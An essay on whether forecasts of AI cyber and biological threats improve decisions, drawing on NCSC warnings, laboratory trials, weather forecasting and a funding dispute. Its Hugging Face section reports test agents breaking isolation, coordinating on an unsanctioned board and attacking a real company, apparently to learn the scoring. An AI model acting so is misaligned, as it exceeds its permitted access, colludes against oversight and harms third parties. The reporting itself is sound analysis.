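The warnings became more urgent in 2026. That spring Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* to expect a rush of software updates, because AI was exposing unnoticed flaws in old code. He advised them to update internet-facing systems first and to automate updates where they could, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies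 (2026), which serve the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned business leaders that AI would transform hacking within months.

| Forecast | Made | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent and more damaging attacks within two years | January 2024 | The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but it began in September 2026 |
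| Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | May 2025 | AI agents broke into a real company in July 2026, and two models later beat a hardened test network unaided |
| A wave of urgent software updates | Spring 2026 | Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October |
| Transformation within months | June 2026 | The rise in attacks began about three months later |

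The NCSC was right about the direction but expected automation to take longer than it did. People did stay involved at first, as it had expected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, while people made a few key decisions. Eight months later, agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

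The mistake was smaller than the word "unlikely" suggests. On the British government's standard scale, the word means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, so the agency expected such forecasts to be wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. A chance that high can still justify a cheap defence, so a manager who read "unlikely" as permission to ignore the possibility misused the forecast.

### The attacks since September

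On 24 November the NCSC said that attackers had combined software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

The attackers were not using new weaknesses, and the agency wrote that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. AI had mainly made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Suppose an organisation has 200 systems on the internet, and each has a 1 percent chance of an overlooked weakness, such as a forgotten password. A person who has time to check only ten of them has about a 10 percent chance of finding a way in. Software that checks all 200 and finds any weakness that exists raises that chance to 87 percent, even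 though the organisation's defences have not changed.

The agency's finding about best practice is plausible, but "nearly everything" is not a measured figure, and investigators who already know how an attacker got in can usually find a rule that someone broke. The example also shows how demanding best practice becomes against a thorough attacker. To cut the chance of at least one weakness from 87 percent to 10 percent, the organisation would have to reduce the failure rate on each system from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

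The patch-wave warning was right about the updates. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise in attacks that took a simpler route, through old weaknesses. An organisation that had followed the spring advice to secure its internet-facing systems first would have been better protected against attacks on both new and old flaws.

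### What defenders did with the warnings

Sistany's figures on the US government's catalogue show that many organisations were already slow to fix known flaws before the warnings of 2026. In its November review, the NCSC still found that even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that had been patchable for some time.

A better forecast of AI's progress would have made little difference to these organisations. Suppose a firm takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers start using the flaw five days after its disclosure, leaving the firm exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' delay to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Installing patches within a week would reduce the exposure by 23 days in either case, so the firm has good reason to do it whether or not the NCSC was right about automation.

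Patching quickly can break the system it is meant to protect, but that is a poor reason to leave a catalogued flaw in a public website unpatched for months.

The Five Eyes agencies wrote that their five practical actions, which included faster patching and replacing unsupported systems, were "not new". The advice was therefore easy for willing executives to follow, but executives had already heard it and decided not to pay for it. Whitehouse had written in 2025 that people knew how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to do so were "not sufficient". Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained in November 2026 of decades of "doing tech on the cheap". Like the hospital managers, whose patients and insurers would bear most of the loss from an attack, many executives probably have little incentive to pay for security.

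The British government responded with Project DROMOS, in which officials used advanced AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. They planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems and found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. The government also committed £70 million to a centre that will search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents intended to detect and block attacks. It plans to consult on whether software companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Liability would directly address companies' incentives, but a consultation is only the start of a long process.

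These announcements came almost three years after the first NCSC forecast. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* gives the cost of recovering from cyberattacks in Britain as £14.7 billion a year. The £130 million for the two new programmes is less than 1 percent of that. The comparison leaves out all other government and company spending on security, but it suggests that the new effort is small relative to the damage.

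The committee wrote in its report of 16 November that the government "appears complacent". This judgment covered Britain's readiness for emergencies of every kind, including war and power cuts, not just its response to AI warnings. But the committee also heard damning evidence about cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, quotes Michael Brunton-Spall, a Government Cyber Unit official, who told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government's plans did not match the severity of the threat.

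The committee also objected that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was too narrow because it left out most of the public sector. The bill had been in development for more than five years, and the government's plan for defending the wider economy was also late. The Cabinet Office replied that it was already doing the work the committee wanted across government and society. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 51 percent of members of the House of Commons surveyed by NCC Group said the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks. NCC Group sells security services, so it has an interest in that result.

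### The Hugging Face break-in as a warning

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a more concrete warning than any forecast. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a cybersecurity test in which they should have been isolated from one another. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. The incident showed that agents could attack a real company without being told to and could organise themselves in large numbers.

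OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", responded within weeks by pausing some of its training and tightening its controls. It could act quickly because it owned the agents and had the authority to stop them. The incident also embarrassed the company, which gave it a reason to act that forecasts rarely provide.

Public authorities moved more slowly. The White House accord of 29 September asked companies for voluntary commitments, and it is unclear how much the break-in influenced it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that its AI's attack on another company was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judgment could make other developers more careful, but probably not for years. By early December, nearly five months after the attack, Congress had not passed any of the three bills that would let the government block a dangerous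 model, and American developers' main new obligations were their own voluntary commitments.

The response was also narrow. The pauses in training addressed the risk that one developer's agents might escape from a test, but did not protect the many organisations that criminals could attack with similar agents. Those attacks began to rise two months later.

### The test results of 1 December

Good security practice may not be enough for much longer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and unlike in earlier tests, the designers did not plant a way in. The network is much harder to attack than the small, weakly defended one in an earlier simulation, which Claude Mythos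 Preview became the first model to complete in April.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

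The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits. The NCSC has found that the AI tools criminals use are noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that future ones may be stealthier. A security team might have noticed GPT-6.2 Astra during a run, which typically lasted 15 hours, but a small organisation without such a team might not notice it at night or over a weekend.

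The results also show how little notice a capability test can give. The success rate went from zero to 100 percent between one model and the next, so anyone tracking only that rate would have seen no sign of danger until it was fully developed. Testers can get earlier notice by recording how far each model gets before it fails, but the organisations at risk still cannot rebuild their networks in the time between two models.

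The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its earlier forecasts matter more for this danger than for the autumn attacks. Firms could have closed old weaknesses in a few weeks, regardless of what the NCSC forecast for 2027, but defences that can catch an AI attacker inside a well-kept network take years to develop. Whitehouse's colleague David Chismon has warned that automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If the agency had forecast in May 2025 that a model would break into a hardened network unaided within 18 months, the government would have had a much stronger reason to start work on Cyber Shield then.

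The weakest part of the response to the cyber attacks that have happened was organisations' failure to use defences they already knew about, but for attacks on well-defended networks it may turn out to have been the forecast.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent without any assumption about AI, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

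Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The forecast was at least five years too late, so it would have been a poor basis for deciding when to have safeguards ready.

The experts also estimated an annual risk of 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, describes the lower figure as close to the original level.

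Officials can use a conditional forecast like this one to estimate how many lives the safeguards would save. The smallest epidemic in the study would kill 100,000 people, so reducing the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If the experts overestimated the benefit tenfold, that figure would still be 85 lives a year.

The estimates are still judgements about events that have never happened. The jump to 1.5 percent also reflects more than the virology test, because people who imagine AI passing it probably imagine other AI advances that would add to the risk.

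### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

Answering questions about experiments is different from carrying them out, so the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks related to making a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind often used in gene therapy. Half of the novices could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

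Before the results were known, 77 people forecast how many volunteers would complete all three tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Practised forecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 people's forecast | 12% | 27% |
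| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages mean that about five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models that are now well over a year old and did not include trained biologists, who may be the first people AI could help do something dangerous, since they already know how to use the equipment and can recognise a bad answer.

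Experts expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, but they then overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Forecasts therefore do not always underestimate AI progress. In the second case, experts were too quick to assume that a beginner's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. An official who had seen only the first error might reasonably have concluded that a catastrophe was closer than the experts thought.

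The trial changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The 0.3 percent estimate is odd because AI had already matched the virologists by the time of the first survey, and the experts in the earlier study had said this would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The later survey had different participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so it does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But an official who had taken 1.5 percent as the current risk would have been using a figure five times the next panel's estimate.

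The later survey is of more practical use because participants said in advance how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their forecasts. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. If half of them succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 percent. A government could turn figures like these into a trigger-action plan by paying for a new trial every year and deciding beforehand which result would lead to which safeguard. Such trials are slow, however, and the models in this one were out of date before most people had read the results.

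### DNA synthesis screening

Anthropic and OpenAI quickly introduced some of the safeguards in the 2025 study, adding protections against biological misuse to their new models that year. They did so voluntarily, and their decisions do not affect open models, whose users can remove safeguards.

Governments have been slower to act on made-to-order DNA. Suppliers can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, and many of the largest already do so voluntarily. This stops careless buyers, but a determined attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, which is why the experts were asked about a legal requirement to screen.

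In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers could still sell to everyone else without screening. On 5 May 2025, about a month after o3's result on the virology test, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version.

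Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers do not have to follow it. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for binding rules came closest to what the experts had considered. Such a proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments before it can take effect.

Officials accepted the warning. Trump's order asked for screening that was more comprehensive and easier to verify, and the British and European measures rest on the same view of the danger. Officials also had a specific remedy, which many suppliers were already using and which would help even against an attacker who had never used an AI model. The weakest step in the response to biological threats was therefore making an agreed defence compulsory.

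The laboratory trial suggests that AI was not yet much help to beginners in 2025, which partly excuses the delay. But officials could not have known this in May of that year, when most forecasters expected the opposite. Even without a better forecast, they could have told funding agencies to enforce the 2024 framework until its replacement was ready.

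## Better forecasts or more responsive institutions

A funder concerned about AI threats can pay for more accurate warnings or for institutions that respond to more of them. When the hospital network's managers respond to 30 percent of warnings (q = 0.3), its existing forecast is worth 14.1 a month, and even a perfect one would be worth only 21. Doubling q to 0.6 would make the existing forecast worth 28.2.

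Improving responsiveness adds more value here because it has more room to improve. A perfect forecast would be worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing one, whereas a q of 0.3 could more than triple. Each investment also makes the other more valuable. Perfecting the forecast adds 6.9 and doubling q adds 14.1, but doing both adds 27.9, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

### When the better forecast wins

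A perfect forecast adds more than a perfect response if managers already respond to most warnings (q above 0.67). The same is true if the existing forecast isn't quite good enough to justify action.

| Situation | Value now | With a perfect forecast | If managers always respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence costs 100, q = 0.3 | 14.1 | 21 | 47 |
| Defence costs 100, q = 0.9 | 42.3 | 63 | 47 |
| Defence costs 400, q = 0.3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

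When defence costs 400, the action threshold is 50 percent, but the chance of an attack after a warning is only 47 percent. Managers would gain nothing by being more responsive, and would lose 4 a month if they acted on every warning. A slightly better forecast would make the warnings worth acting on. Cutting the false positive rate from 10 to 8 percent would raise the chance of an attack after a warning to 53 percent.

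The choice also depends on price. With defence at 100 and q at 0.3, the sharper forecast from the earlier example adds about 3.5 a month, so doubling q is better value unless it costs about four times as much as the forecast. It could easily cost that much, because a round-the-clock team with authority to shut down systems is expensive, but the same team could also respond to fires and software failures.

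A large advantage of forecasts is that many organisations can share them. Suppose 50 similar networks could all use the sharper forecast, which costs 100 a month, while a team that doubles q costs each network 10. No network would buy the forecast on its own, but each would gain from hiring a team. A national funder with 100 to spend, however, could add about 172 in value by paying for the forecast, compared with 141 by paying for ten teams. A legal duty to respond can also reach every network at once, though getting a legislature to pass it may be harder than getting a research grant from a donor.

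### Where better forecasts have paid

The best evidence that forecasts are worth their cost comes from weather forecasting. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studies all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. It reconstructs the official wind forecasts for each county one to three days before landfall and compares them with the actual winds, the damage and federal emergency spending.

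Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds got $36 million more in federal money for protective measures, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties with a forecast of weaker winds. When a forecast put wind speeds 10 metres per second too low, damage in the county was $220 million higher than it would have been with a perfect forecast of the same storm.

In 2007, after two disastrous hurricane seasons, the US government began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4 percent a year before the programme and shrank by 3 percent a year after it began. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019.

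That comparison probably overstates the programme's value, because forecasts also improved through better satellites and observations, partly funded from other budgets. But the benefit per hurricane was larger than the entire 2015 federal budget for weather forecasting. A more serious weakness is that the spending records have no dates, so some of the "protective" money may have paid for rescues after landfall. NOAA, the agency responsible for the forecasts, also funded the study.

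Ordinary temperature forecasts also save lives. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compared US deaths from 2005 to 2017 with the temperature forecasts issued a day ahead. At a given actual temperature, more people died if the forecast had been too mild, but forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce deaths. Halving the errors would save about 2,200 lives a year. People's electricity use and daily activities also changed with the forecasts, which suggests they were acting on them.

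But staying indoors or running an air conditioner has a cost. After subtracting such costs, Shrader and colleagues estimate the benefit of halving forecast errors at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the value of the lives saved.

For a 2026 paper, *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Stephan Thies and colleagues asked professional forecasters how much they expected accuracy to improve. If the forecasters are right, annual heat deaths in the United States could be 18 percent lower by 2100 than without the improvement, according to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), an interview with the two lead researchers. The main estimate assumes that people keep responding to forecasts as they do now. Thies warns that this could change in either direction, and that people who come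 to rely on very good forecasts may be less prepared when one is wrong.

The clearest test of whether forecasts change decisions comes from India, where farmers have to choose what to plant before they know when the monsoon will begin. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana. Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast about 40 days before the rains, those in another 100 received nothing, and those in the remaining 50 were offered insurance.

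The forecast moved farmers' expectations 26 percent closer to the date the monsoon actually began. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that farmers planted 21 percent more land if they learned that the rains would come earlier than they had expected, which usually means a better harvest, and 22 percent less if they learned that the rains would come later. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent in villages with the forecast, but severe floods that July made the effect on profits hard to measure.

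The trial happened in a year when the forecast was right. Tests on past data suggest it is right about 73 percent of the time, so the average benefit over many years would probably be smaller, and some farmers would lose money by trusting it.

Most other trials had similar results. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that farmers changed their behaviour in five of six randomised trials. In the other trial, in the state of Maharashtra, farmers may not have noticed the forecasts, which were mixed in with prices and crop advice in up to a hundred messages a month. Four trials found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer.

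In 2025 India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, at a total cost of about 2.7 cents per farmer. At that cost, the programme would pay for itself if one farmer in 100 gained $5. The commission's secretariat is at the University of Chicago, which helped to run the programme, so the commission isn't a neutral judge of it. The economist Michael Kremer also discloses that he sits on the board of Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that worked on the programme.

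Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that 31 to 52 percent of farmers surveyed in two states changed their planting decisions. These figures aren't estimates of q, because some farmers had no reason to change a plan that was already right. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a more informative comparison in Odisha. Farmers in 57 randomly chosen areas got the forecast by recorded phone call as well as text message, while those in 61 other areas got only the text. Both groups got the same forecast, so any difference in planting would show what better delivery adds. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with forecasts of AI threats.

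Farmers are unusually well placed to use forecasts. They can act without anyone's permission, they bear the loss if they don't, and they get a new forecast every year, which helps them learn whether to trust the source. Hurricane forecasts had a different advantage because a federal fund could pay for protection. A firm deciding when to patch its servers has some of these advantages, but the cyber record shows that many firms still leave known flaws open. A government deciding whether to block an AI model has almost none of these advantages.

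### The 2026 dispute over forecasting grants

In 2026 a dispute broke out over whether forecasting deserves charitable money. Much of the money for forecasting research has come from effective altruism, a movement whose donors try to do as much good as possible with each dollar. One critic, a former forecaster who had ranked first on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year, put the total at nearly $100 million, spent on platforms, tournaments, software and research. The critic argued that almost nobody could point to an important decision that the spending had improved.

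The critic compared this record with other causes that the same donors support, where results can be measured in hens freed from cages or lives saved by malaria nets. Donors can reasonably fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, but only if they stop funding the ones that fail. The critic also thought forecasting survives partly because it is fun. People who move a market's estimate from 57 to 53 percent feel they have improved the world's knowledge, whether or not anyone needed the estimate.

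The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars in grants, agreed with some of this and said the field had been far less influential than its supporters hoped. But the chief executive added that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior US national security officials, though most of the details were confidential. Other benefits were diffuse, such as citations in major reports on AI safety, and the chief executive thought the fairest comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure.

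One of the institute's public examples meets the standard of showing who decided what. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and the results showed that progress on those tests did not explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving cited the tournament when it offered money for better tests, and the institute says the forecasts partly inspired the offer. But the offer pays for more measurement, and it is not yet clear whether better tests will lead anyone to take defensive action.

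The confidential cases might be more important, but outsiders can give them little weight. The institute says it has shown them to its funders, which provides some check, but funders also have a reason to believe their past grants were wise. An independent reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, choose a sample of the cases, and ask the officials involved what they would have done without the forecast. During the dispute, a researcher who helps run a forecasting platform for social scientists offered to describe private cases to an outside observer. The researcher also suggested estimating how much of an organisation's spending the forecasts inform and how much they change it.

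Forecasts can also influence policy in the wrong direction. Another participant argued that practised forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened AI companies' policies. The institute replied that its work with the companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which practised forecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answers part of the objection, but the two groups can agree and both be wrong, as they were when they expected AI to match expert virologists years later than it did.

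Both main participants disclosed their interests. The chief executive's job depends on forecasting grants. The critic has a strong personal record as a forecaster and would gain status if people valued forecasting more, so the critic was arguing against that interest. This makes the critic's sincerity easier to believe, but being good at forecasting does not make someone good at evaluating grants, and someone who has publicly given up an activity may also want to show that it was a waste of time.

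They disagree mainly about how to value a small chance of a large benefit. The biological safeguards that experts considered in 2025 would, by their estimates, save at least 850 lives a year. If forecasting research raised the chance that governments adopt the safeguards by one percentage point, it would save 8.5 lives a year on average. At the $9.39 million per life that Molina and Rudik use for hurricane deaths, that is worth about $80 million a year. The research would then repay the $100 million in 15 months.

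The critic distrusts calculations like this because people are bad at estimating small percentages. That is a good reason for caution here, since no evidence supports an estimate of one percentage point over a tenth of a point or zero. Donors can also save a life for less than $9.39 million by buying malaria nets, so forecasting has to meet a higher standard for them than for a government.

The critic has the better case about the public record, because after this much spending the field should be able to point to more than a few decisions it influenced. The critic's case for ending all the grants is weaker. A prediction market on sports results and a study of how much a specific safeguard would reduce a risk are both called forecasting, but only the study is designed to help someone make a decision, and the two have little else in common. Donors could stop paying for general platforms, which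 private investors now fund on a huge scale, and still pay for studies that a named official has requested.

### Planning that depends less on forecasts

A government can also prepare for several threats without knowing which will come. Suppose a backup system costs the hospital network 50 a month and would save it 400 in a cyberattack, a flood or a major software failure. The 10 percent chance of an attack doesn't justify the expense on its own, because the average saving is only 40. If the other two events together add 7 percentage points to the risk, the average saving is 68 and the system is worth buying. The network needs only a rough estimate of the combined risk, good enough to tell whether it is above 12.5 percent.

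Capability-based planning applies this idea to a whole government. Mengesha and colleagues tried it for AI in their August 2026 pilot. They imagined four kinds of crisis, in which people use AI for cyberattacks, use it for biological attacks, use it to seize power, or lose control of it. They varied three features within each kind. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval.

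This variety is meant to keep planners from preparing only for the threat they are already thinking about. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, once based a list of national capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list was skewed towards terrorist attacks as a result.

The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI model already in use. For each crisis, a rater asks whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores how much the capability would change the outcome and how much harm it might do to other people.

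Officials can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might want capabilities that would help in the most crises without backfiring, while another might count only those that would change the course of a crisis. In the pilot, mobilising institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But under the second, stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 percent of the crises, while containing models in use qualified in 32 percent, more than any other capability.

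Nearly all of the rated capabilities would need preparation in advance. Some of that preparation is cheap. For example, a government could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and identify whom it would have to call at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators.

The results are only illustrative, because the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full exercise with several raters would take thousands of judgements. The scores also leave out what each capability would cost and whether any particular country already has it.

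The method still requires some prediction. The pilot gives every scenario equal weight, which is an assumption about what matters. Suppose one capability helps in 20 scenarios and another helps in five different ones. The first looks four times as useful, but if those five scenarios account for 80 percent of the danger, the second is more useful. Raters also have to guess how fast a crisis would unfold to judge whether officials could improvise a response.

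The pilot also does not show when to pay for expensive preparations, but forecasts are useful for deciding this. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments, like defence planners, plan for a range of scenarios without waiting for agreement on their probabilities, and choose in advance which observations would make them revise the plan. One of their examples is AI completing software projects that take several weeks. A government could name its lead agencies now and use such a signal to decide when to build the more expensive capabilities.

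### What a funder should ask before paying for a forecast

A funder should first ask who will use the forecast. The answer should name an office and a decision, such as the agency that sets safety conditions for biology grants and its revision of those conditions next year. It also helps if the office has agreed to take part, because forecasters who write the questions alone may give precise answers that don't bear on any decision the office has to make.

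The funder should then ask what result would change the user's choice. The funder can find this out cheaply, before any research begins, by showing the user several invented results. The hospital managers could say what they would do if the chance of an attack next month were 5, 20 or 47 percent. If they would do nothing in every case, a more accurate number won't help them, and the money would be better spent on finding out why. If they would put up their defences at 20 percent but not at 5, the forecast only needs to be precise enough to distinguish those two probabilities.

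Invented results can also reveal that the user wants a different kind of forecast, such as a conditional one. If an official wants to know how an attack would work, a technical explanation would be more useful than a probability.

Finally, the funder should check whether the user can act in time. It should add up the time needed to produce the forecast, reach a decision and put the defence in place, and compare the total with how soon the harm could come. A nine-month study followed by a six-month consultation and a year of building takes 27 months, which is too long for a threat that may be 18 months away. The user must also have the authority and money to act. If either is missing, the funder could pay for a legal review, an emergency drill or a reserve fund before the forecast.

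Some research will fail these questions and still deserve support. Work on how to score forecasts, for instance, may help many users whom nobody can name yet. A funder can set aside part of its budget for such work and judge it as basic research rather than by whether it changed particular decisions.

For everything else, the funder should write down the answers before making the grant and check back with the user a year later. If the agency got the result it said would change its mind but did nothing, the next grant should probably go towards its ability to respond.
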